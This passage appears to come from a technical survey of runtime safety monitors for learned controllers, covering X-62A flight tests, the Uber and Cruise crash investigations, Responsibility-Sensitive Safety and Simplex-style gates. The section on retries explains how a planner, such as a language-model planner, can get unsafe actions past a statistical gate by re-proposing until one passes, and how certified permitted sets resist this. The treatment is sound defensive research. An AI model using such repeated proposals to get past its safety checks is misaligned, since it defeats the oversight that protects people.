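6. **Requirements.** They write a rule that would prevent the scenario. The filter must be able to compute its answer within a portion of each cycle, which leaves time to spare.

The aircraft can collide without any component in this chain failing. The network may output a poor command and the filter may calculate the right correction, but the correction arrives one cycle too late. A test that checked only whether the filter's corrections were right would miss this.

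The same command from the filter to the selector produced many other requirements. The following are some of them:

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The filter sends a command that leads to a collision | The aircraft flies at an angle of attack for which nobody designed the filter | The filter must work over the whole range that the safety trips allow |
| The filter sends a command that leads to a collision | A position report is wrong | The filter must check its inputs against recent values and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot |
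| The filter sends a speed in feet per second when the selector expects knots | The two parts use different units | The filter must use the selector's units and format |
| The filter sends no safe command | No safe command exists | The filter should alert the pilot |
| The filter sends no safe command | The crew switches it back on when the aircraft is already too close to the leader | The control panel must check the distance and warn the crew first |

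The last row shows how a crew could break the safety proof's starting assumption, a recoverable state, with a switch.

The analysis also found a possible conflict between the two wrappers that testing each one separately could miss. A safety trip disconnects both the network and the filter. If the filter made the aircraft swerve hard enough to exceed a limit while avoiding the leader, the trip would switch off collision avoidance mid-manoeuvre and leave the pilot to finish it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to stay within the trips' limits, and ask how large a buffer it needs.

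The filter does not cover some separation rules. Within 500 feet, for example, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail, and between 100 and 300 feet the closing speed should stay below 10 feet per second. The network learns to follow these rules through penalties in training, but no software enforces them in flight, and the safety pilot decides whether to step in.

The pilot is also the main safeguard against a common-cause failure. The network, the filter and the safety trips all receive the same reports of the two aircraft's positions. If those reports are wrong but plausible, all three can act on the same error. The pilot can check by looking out of the window, which the analysis requires. This is sensible for a test flight, but the test aircraft stands in for an uncrewed one. An operational version would need another independent source of position, and something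 to take over wherever the requirements rely on alerting the pilot.

STPA does not estimate how likely any scenario is. Hobbs and colleagues leave the acceptable rates of missed and unneeded interventions for later in the design process, and describe the requirements as work in progress. The list of scenarios is also only as complete as the analysts' knowledge. It is useful because engineers can turn each scenario into a test, such as timing the filter's slowest calculation on the real flight computer.

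### What flights add to simulation

A simulator contains only the effects that its programmers put into it, so it can miss aerodynamic effects, sensor noise and computing delays that occur in real flight. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, said that the December 2022 flights had no major problems but showed some differences from the simulations. DARPA does not describe these differences, but they are a good reason not to rely on a simulated safety record alone.

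Flight tests also let engineers introduce one danger at a time. In the Have Leash plan, the leader can at first be a computer simulation whose position the real wingman receives by radio, so an error causes only a simulated collision. Have Raider, an earlier test with a conventional controller, took a similar precaution with the wrapper itself. An automatic system for avoiding midair collisions ran in the background and only recorded when it would have taken over, while the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding a collision. Running a wrapper this way is an easy way to count its unneeded interventions before giving it any control.

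A pilot on standby makes these tests acceptable but limits their value as evidence. If the pilot takes over, the test does not show whether the controller or the wrapper would have prevented the accident. Otherwise, the flight shows that the controller handled that situation, but the wrapper may never have had to act. To test the wrapper, engineers have to trigger it deliberately, as the Auto GCAS pilots did 1,670 times. The Have Leash plan includes such tests of the filter, using scripted commands instead of the network.

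There were also only 21 flights, so a type of event that never occurred could still happen in as many as about one flight in seven. Even that limit assumes that the controller stayed the same, but the teams kept changing the software. The flights support the claim that learned controllers can fly a fighter under close protection, but they provide little evidence about how often any one version would fail without that protection.

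More recent tests have kept this arrangement. In the Have Remy project, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin trained controllers to evade missiles in varied simulations, then flew the best ones on the X-62A against simulated missiles. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* reports that the human pilots took off themselves, used a tablet to hand over control and stayed ready to take it back.

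The Air Force's planned drone wingmen will have no pilot on board to take over. In April 2026, General Atomics' YFQ-42A prototype crashed because of a fault in its newly designed autopilot, the company's president told Aviation Week (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). If a new controller had flown the X-62A towards a limit, a safety trip developed decades earlier would have intervened first, and then a pilot.

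## Automated cars: two accidents and the safety layers in use now

Automated cars use learned components to detect other road users and predict their paths. Developers protect against failures with emergency braking, rules for what the car does after a fault or a collision and, in test cars, a human operator. Investigators have published detailed data on two accidents in which this protection failed. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while carrying out its fallback.

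### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's data. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

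| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | vehicle | outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | unknown object | stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | vehicle | stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
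| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | bicycle | stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | bicycle | fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | bicycle | an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
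| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | | the operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, when the car was about 350 feet away. But whenever the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. Suppose a person is 5 m to the left of the car's lane and, a second later, 3.7 m. The two positions give a speed of 1.3 m/s, so the person will reach the lane in about three seconds. The second position alone gives no speed, and without one the software predicted that an object would stay where it was.

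When a classification lasted long enough, the software also used what objects of that class usually do to predict her path. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

### Separating the classification error from the design choices

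The NTSB does not specify which parts of Uber's software were trained, but a learned component normally classifies objects from sensor data. Such a component will make mistakes, especially with a person who is partly hidden by a bicycle. The rule that discarded her earlier positions was a design choice, and it prevented the system from predicting her path when its classification of her changed. Uber could also have foreseen the situation. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had reported occasionally meeting pedestrians who crossed between junctions, and the operators' training covered such pedestrians.

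Further choices limited what the car could do once it recognised the danger. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator during that second. Afterwards, it braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

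Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, for a recall of Cruise's software over unexpected braking, warns that such braking could cause a car following closely to run into the back. But Uber's delay held back the brakes in the situations where they were most needed.

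The limit of 5 m/s³ on how quickly braking could increase was probably more harmful than the one-second delay. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking at once under that limit, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the brakes would have needed over a second to reach full permitted force. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the accident, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These figures are rough and ignore delays in the brakes themselves, but they show that removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little.

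The car also came from the factory with a suitable wrapper, a Volvo system that used a radar and a camera to detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake automatically. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies considered the systems incompatible. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the variations, braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the maximum speed at which Volvo's system was meant to handle pedestrians. However, a British test organisation repeated the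 scenario on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, which avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### The operator as the last fallback

With Volvo's system off, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She last looked down six seconds before the impact, for five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the accident site.

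The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention when people supervise a machine that usually works. In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but Uber did not use them effectively to monitor their attention. Developers who rely on an operator as the fallback need evidence that the operator is paying attention, as they would need evidence for automatic brakes.

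After the accident, Uber changed nearly every layer. The software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross between junctions. It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and then left Volvo's system on, with rules for handling conflicting brake commands. Two people sat in each car, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for a long time.

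Uber also simulated the accident with the new software, which started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. This confirms that the changes address the known failure mechanism, but it is weak evidence about other accidents, because Uber's engineers knew about this one when they revised the software. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

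### San Francisco, October 2023: the collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi waited at a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. Cruise later commissioned a legal report on the accident from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one from the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

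After the light turned green, a woman walked across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane. A learned component had correctly predicted that she would leave the lane in time, but oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the next lane, in front of the Nissan. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the software's predictions for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users.

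The Nissan struck the pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the car. According to Exponent, the robotaxi would have avoided hitting her if it had braked at that instant, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. It sent its brake command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. In its summary of the findings, Cruise wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her". The collision was unavoidable for a car with this software, and probably for a human driver, but a computer that reacted immediately could have stopped in time.

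The car could brake for an object without classifying it correctly, a protection the Tempe car lacked, and this part of the design worked well. By the time of the impact, the software was mostly no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but it still detected something in the road ahead and braked in case it was a person.

### When the fallback causes the injury

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping for good. The movement was part of a fallback called a minimal risk condition, in which an automated car that can't continue its trip brings itself to a stable stop. Koopman notes that, despite the name, a stable stop does not necessarily carry the lowest possible risk.

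After a collision, the robotaxi could either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on factors such as who was involved, how severe the collision seemed and which part of the car was hit. The decision to pull over therefore relied on the car identifying the collision correctly. Here it mistook a frontal impact with a pedestrian for a side impact.

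The misreading arose just before contact, when the bodywork hid most of the woman from the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light. According to the technical explanation quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024), the lidar that supplied the collision detector detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A map error also contributed, because the car did not register that it was already in the outermost lane and did not need to pull over.

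This was a common-cause failure, because poor tracking of one person both delayed the braking and led the collision detector to choose the wrong fallback. Other sensors could have helped, since a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because her legs made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

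The recoverable set for pulling over excludes every state with a person in front of or under the car. Cruise's software moved the car because it had no record of a person there. After a collision, damage and blind spots make the sensors less reliable, so failing to detect someone is poor evidence that the space is empty.

Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm of dragging that person and S the harm of blocking the lane until someone has checked. Moving at once is better only if

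p × H < S.

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a few minutes, pulling over is justified only when the chance of dragging someone is below one in 10,000. The software had just braked for an object it treated as a possible person, so there was no basis for assuming the chance was that low. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote assistants after any detected collision.

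Staying put can be dangerous too, for example on a motorway or if the car catches fire. Cruise had also faced strong public criticism for robotaxis that blocked streets and emergency vehicles, and Koopman suggests this pressure may have influenced the design. That is plausible, but the reports do not confirm it.

### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 driverless systems in November 2023. It said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The recall report does not describe the new rule, so readers cannot judge how it would handle a different collision. The update also changed only the car's behaviour after an impact and did not address the late braking or the failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit the woman.

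When the California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle department, suspended Cruise's permits, it judged the cars unsafe for public operation and wrote that pulling over had increased the risk of further injury. It also objected that Cruise had not disclosed the manoeuvre at a meeting the day after the accident. Cruise said it had tried to play the full video there, and the law firm's report found that connection problems had probably prevented officials from seeing it properly.

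The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA closed it in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The recall concerned how the cars responded to a collision, so it left the question about caution largely unanswered.

The evidence on Cruise is less independent than the evidence on Uber. The NTSB, a public agency, published detailed findings, whereas Cruise paid for both reports and Exponent's is heavily redacted. The law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (Smith, 2024). Koopman therefore advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. That makes findings that count against Cruise, such as the chance to avoid the first impact, more credible than those that excuse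 it.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A wrapper for driving needs rules that separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS can be wrapped around any planner, learned or not. If the planner's action would break a rule, the wrapper substitutes a prescribed response, usually braking.

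The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to a car ahead travelling in the same direction:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

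Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 m before it brakes and another 44.1 m before it stops, while the front car travels 25 m before it stops. The safe distance is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m. RSS extends the calculation in the braking example at the start to moving obstacles. If the car ahead is stationary and ρ is 0.1 s, the formula gives 42.8 m, the same distance at which the Simplex switch had to act in that example.

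The proof is by induction, as for Simplex. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has to brake at b or harder after its response time, which prevents a collision as long as the assumptions hold. Similar rules cover sideways distances, right of way and places where parked cars or buildings could hide someone. RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a collision, given a definition of what other road users can reasonably do, but the car could still be in one. A pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car probably falls outside that definition.

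The main criticism is that the guarantee depends on numbers the car does not know. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast, 2019) raises this criticism and examines how slopes, road surfaces and differences between vehicles affect the formula. In the example above, if the designers assume that the front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most, the safe distance falls to 21 m. If the front car actually brakes at 8 m/s², that gap is more than 8 m too short. The front car could also hit something and stop almost instantly, which no realistic value of B allows for.

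Supporters of RSS reply that planning for the worst case would make driving impossible. If the car ahead could stop instantly, the safe distance at 20 m/s would be 54 m, and in city traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap. The assumptions in RSS are explicit, so regulators and the public can debate and set them. An industry standard, IEEE 2846, lists the kinds of assumption developers should make but lets them choose the values. The reply is a convincing defence of the method, but a safety claim still needs evidence for the values chosen.

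RSS also takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. In Tempe, the software placed the woman outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, so a check that used this information would have found no danger before then. By then the car was about 28 m away and needed 38 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception errors separately and propose redundant sensing systems. If two systems each miss one object in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same object only once in 100 million. But the errors may not be independent, because darkness or rain could defeat both systems.

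### What developers claim about current safety layers

Developers now give learned components more of the driving task and describe separate layers that limit them. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, said in December 2025 that an onboard validation layer checks the trajectories its learned model generates. In January 2026, Nvidia, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, described a design that pairs a learned system with a conventional rule-based one. The learned system drives when an evaluator's confidence that it can drive safely is high enough, and the rule-based system takes over otherwise.

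These are company claims. They describe designs more than results, and they do not give rates of missed dangers or unnecessary interventions. Nvidia's design is similar to Simplex, with the evaluator as the monitor and the rule-based system as the fallback. Its protection depends on how often the evaluator is confident and wrong, and on whether both systems use the same picture of the road. A validation layer has the same weakness as NASA's runway rule if it takes its list of objects from the learned model it checks.

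Two Waymo recalls show what such layers have to catch. In May 2025, Waymo announced a recall of software in about 1,200 cars after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers, which are thin or hang above the road. In December 2025, it announced another because its cars could drive past stopped school buses that had their warning lights on. A trajectory past a school bus may be illegal and dangerous even if it causes no collision, so a layer that checks only for collisions would allow it. The layer has to contain the rule about school buses and detect when it applies.

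Cruise's *Why We Do AV Recalls* describes an earlier recall, after a robotaxi braked too late and hit the back of a bus at about 10 mph. The company traced the late braking to an error in predicting the movement of articulated vehicles, which have two connected sections. A distance check based on the measured position of the rear section could have caught the error without a correct prediction.

### From mechanisms to crash rates

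An accident report can show convincingly how an accident happened when it has detailed recordings and investigators can test what would have happened under other conditions, as in the Tempe report. But investigators start from a known accident, so they do not learn how often the same conditions occurred without harm. Uber's 50,000 earlier trips on the route cannot be used to estimate this, because most probably involved nobody crossing at night with a bicycle, and the number of such encounters is unknown.

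Earlier incidents also gave little warning of the Tempe crash. In the 18 months before it, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. A developer using these records to decide what to fix would have worked on rear-end collisions.

NHTSA's figures for Cruise have a similar gap. The company identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, of which five ended in a collision and three in an injury. The summary gives no mileage, so these numbers do not yield a crash rate. The counts also depend on which events Cruise recorded as conflicts.

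From past driving data and simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range that shows how uncertain the estimate was. Its chief executive at the time called the accident an extremely rare "edge case", and Cruise kept the fleet running for more than three weeks. But if all 950 systems drove 100 miles a day, such a collision would occur about once every three and a half months to three years.

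Data from many miles of driving are better evidence of how often automated cars crash than individual accidents are. Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's crashes with suspected serious injuries were 85 per cent less frequent, and its injury crashes with pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but its authors work for Waymo. The comparison also depends on how they estimated human crashes, many of which go unreported to the police.

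The reductions are large enough to support the claim that the service had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar roads. But 56.7 million miles is too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. At the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would be expected to result in fewer than one death over that distance.

A fleet can also have a good overall rate and a serious defect. If a fleet had a fault as rare as Cruise estimated its own to be, the chance of driving 56.7 million miles without the fault occurring would be between 0.3 and 57 per cent. Software updates weaken the evidence further, as with the X-62A.

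## Runtime gates that must hold for any learned controller

A Simplex wrapper is meant to let engineers retrain or replace the learned controller without a new safety argument, as the X-62A teams did behind unchanged safety trips. The proof supports this for a controller that proposes one action at each decision, but many newer planners send several proposals to the gate, the monitor that every action must pass before it reaches the actuators. For example, a language model that plans a robot's movements can keep sending new plans after each refusal until one passes.

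### How retries get past a gate

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a theoretical draft preprint, work out what retries do to the guarantee. Suppose the gate judges each proposal with a statistical test, such as a learned estimate of danger or a few random simulations. The test lets an unsafe proposal through with probability α. Suppose also that everything the planner proposes in the current state is unsafe. If the tests err independently, the gate refuses all of k proposals with probability (1 − α)^k, so the chance that an unsafe one gets through is

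1 − (1 − α)^k.

With α = 0.05, this is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. Repeated tries are enough to cause this increase, even if the planner is not hostile and has no information about the gate.

The growth depends on how the errors are related. If a single wrong sensor reading causes all of them, retrying makes no difference and the chance stays at α. In the worst case, no two errors coincide, and the chance is kα, up to a maximum of 1. To keep the total at or below 5 per cent over 50 tries without knowing how the errors are related, an engineer would have to test each proposal at 0.1 per cent. A test that strict will usually refuse many safe actions.

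### Certifying the permitted set in advance

The gate should calculate the whole set of permitted actions before it receives any proposal. An unsafe action can then get through only if the set contains one, in which case a planner might propose it. The worst-case probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal therefore equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action, however many proposals the planner makes.

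The car in the braking example is travelling at 20 m/s. Its sensor reports a gap of 44 m, which is almost certainly right to within 1.5 m. The gate uses the shortest likely gap, 42.5 m, and calculates that any acceleration up to 1.2 m/s² still leaves enough room to stop. If the planner proposes a thousand accelerations, the gate rejects all those above 1.2 m/s², and the rest are safe unless the real gap is shorter than 42.5 m. The chance of that sensor error is the same whether the planner makes one proposal or a thousand.

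If the gate calculates the set by a fixed rule, the probability of a violation during a whole run is at most Γ + η. Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the range the gate allows for, and η is the remaining risk in the design, including the fallback. The range has to be right for all measurements at once, because thirteen separate 95 per cent ranges with independent errors are all correct only 51 per cent of the time.

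The guarantee also requires that the planner cannot bypass the gate. A rule that waives the check when the planner reports high confidence would allow this, because the gate would never check a planner that always reported high confidence. Permitted actions must also lead only to states in the fallback's recoverable set.

A Simplex switch or a control barrier function filter already meets the requirement if it has the exact state and a correct model, because a fixed calculation determines which actions pass. Retries become dangerous when designers replace that calculation with a separate statistical test of each proposed action.

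### When two situations look alike

A gate also needs enough information to tell safe situations from unsafe ones. Suppose a delivery robot comes to a glass door. Driving on is safe if the door is open and unsafe if it is closed, but the camera pictures are almost the same. Let a be the probability that the gate lets the robot drive on when the door is closed, and b the probability that it stops the robot when the door is open. Let d measure how well the robot's observations distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that

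a + b + d ≥ 1.

The gate's decision depends only on what the robot observes, so the probability that it permits the action can differ between the two cases by at most d. That probability is 1 − b when the door is open and a when it is closed, so 1 − b − a ≤ d, which is the same inequality.

If d is 0.1 and the gate may let the robot drive at a closed door only 1 per cent of the time, it must stop the robot at 89 per cent or more of open doors. Better software cannot lower that figure, and more pictures help only if they show some difference between open and closed doors.

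The designers can keep glass doors off the route, so that the gate never has to detect them, or let the robot creep forward so slowly that touching the glass does no harm. The robot can also stop and call for help, or carry an ultrasonic sensor, which increases d. Alternatively, the designers can accept a limited risk of hitting the door. The same sensing limit applies to the runway monitor that shares TaxiNet's camera. Where a side marking and the centreline look the same in the picture, training cannot help the monitor tell them apart.

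### Language-model planners

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes an architecture for physical systems that use language models or models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The models would assist without controlling the system directly. Separate software would check their plans against an explicit description of the objects in the scene, their positions and the rules that apply. A Simplex layer would supervise the system while it runs.

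The scene description is the weak point, because sensor noise and unfamiliar scenes can introduce errors. The paper therefore calls for perception software that reports its uncertainty and labels objects it cannot identify as unknown. It also suggests using language and vision models to help build the description. If such a model leaves out a person, the gate may permit a path through where that person is standing, which would be a common-cause failure of the planner and the gate.

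The paper is a research agenda, and Wan and colleagues report no experiments, so neither source shows how often a gate around a language-model planner would let an unsafe action through or stop a safe one.

### A fallback without a proof

The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues runs a check at every decision instead of requiring a proof that the fallback is safe. The stored command sequence must end in behavior that can continue indefinitely, such as standing still or, for aircraft, flying apart on straight courses.

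The researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on groups of simulated F-16s, with the ACAS Xu networks generating the fallback sequences. The aircraft start on a circle, and the main controller sends each one straight to the other side, so that they would all meet in the middle. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 ft of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 ft apart, above the required 1,500 ft. With 15 aircraft, two collided under the networks alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept them all at least 1,500.5 ft apart.

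The checks also reduced unneeded interventions. Four aircraft crossed safely under either system, but the networks alone kept them 5,342 ft apart and forced long detours. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 ft apart, on routes much closer to the straight paths the main controller had chosen.

A margin of half a foot was possible only because the monitor's model matched the simulated aircraft. A real system would have to allow for wind and sensor errors. For seven simple robots, a check that covered either sensor errors or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds. Checking aircraft is harder. The researchers' laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating 15 of them one after another for a minute ahead would take about 16 seconds, and the system chooses new commands every two seconds. The aircraft would remain safe on their stored sequences, but the main controller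 would rarely be in control unless several processors shared the work.

### A monitor that uses learned outputs

Safety standards normally bar a monitor from using unverified outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* relaxes this rule for automated cars. Its monitor finds obstacles with lidar and a conventional geometric method that is certain to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. This guarantee determines the maximum speed from which the car can always stop in time. An earlier version of the monitor had no lane information, so it also stopped the car for obstacles beside its lane. The new monitor takes the lane boundaries from the learned driving model. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores the rest.

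The monitor protects only against obstacles that the learned detector misses. It may use another learned output only if that output neither feeds into the detector nor depends on it. If the output fed into the detector, a single error could cause both the detector and the monitor to fail. The paper excludes outputs that depend on the detector because its analysis does not cover the feedback loop they would create. The monitor may use lane boundaries. If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the guarantee no longer applies, but the paper argues that a car with the wrong lane boundaries is unsafe anyway. In the test system, both outputs came from the same driving model and the same sensor data, so a joint failure is a real possibility.

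The researchers tested the monitor in a driving simulator without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. Each entry in the table covers ten runs:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 | 10 |
| Earlier monitor | 0 | 1 |
| Monitor with lane boundaries | 0 | 7 |

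The car always stopped when there was an obstacle in its lane, which ended the run. In a separate simulation, the monitor instead sent the obstacle's position to the planner, which then planned again, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. This is also a retry, but it does not add another chance of a random error because the monitor applies a fixed check to the new plan.

The results support the claim that lane information prevents unneeded stops. They provide little evidence about ordinary traffic, because the guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the tests also assumed correct lane detection. The design only partly fulfills the original promise, because retraining the driving model can change its lane boundaries, and engineers would need new evidence about lane detection before the monitor could use them.

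### Policies that depend on correction

Reinforcement learning often takes place inside a wrapper that keeps the learner from doing damage while it experiments. The learned rule for choosing actions, called a policy, may then work only with the wrapper in place. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this with 880 simulated agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Some agents balanced a pendulum, and others docked a spacecraft in two or three dimensions under a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached. The researchers trained ten agents in each configuration, then ran each agent 100 times with the wrapper and 100 times without it.

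The table shows the share of successful runs for one learning algorithm and a Simplex wrapper that simulates its fallback. Some agents received a penalty in training whenever the wrapper intervened:

| Task | Penalty | With wrapper | Without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
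| Docking, three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

The researchers conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the wrapper, and that this is partly due to chance, because agents trained the same way differed. Penalties made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. The most consistently successful agents were trained without a wrapper and penalized for violations. Training without a wrapper is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine.

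A success rate can also hide unsafe behaviour. In tests of a different Simplex wrapper, which used a stored safe region, agents trained without penalties docked in 85 per cent of runs with the wrapper and 83 per cent without it. But without the wrapper they broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run, so the similar docking rates do not show that they could operate safely on their own. Agents trained with penalties broke the limit about once per run.

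A wrapper's corrections can hide an unsafe policy, as happened with one group of pendulum agents. During training, the researchers replaced each unsafe action in the agents' records with the wrapper's correction. With the wrapper on, these agents kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps of every run, but the wrapper intervened an average of 28 times per run. Without it, the average run ended after 65 steps.

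### Removing the filter, in simulation and in flight

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles, using a control barrier function filter. When they removed the filter from a conventionally trained policy, 98.3 per cent of runs included a collision. One cause is that the filter turns many different proposed actions into the same safe action, so training rewards the policy for an unsafe proposal when the corrected action turns out well. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy has no experience of them.

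The researchers wanted to remove the filter because it needs the position and proposed action of every robot. With 20 robots, it takes 16.9 of the 50 milliseconds available for each decision. They first trained a policy only on the actions that the robots had carried out, which reduced collisions to 8.0 per cent of runs. They then added artificial near-collisions, calculated what the filter would do in each and trained the policy to imitate it. This policy had no collisions in 300 runs. With 16 robots, it collided in 7.0 per cent of runs, compared with 100 per cent without the artificial near-collisions.

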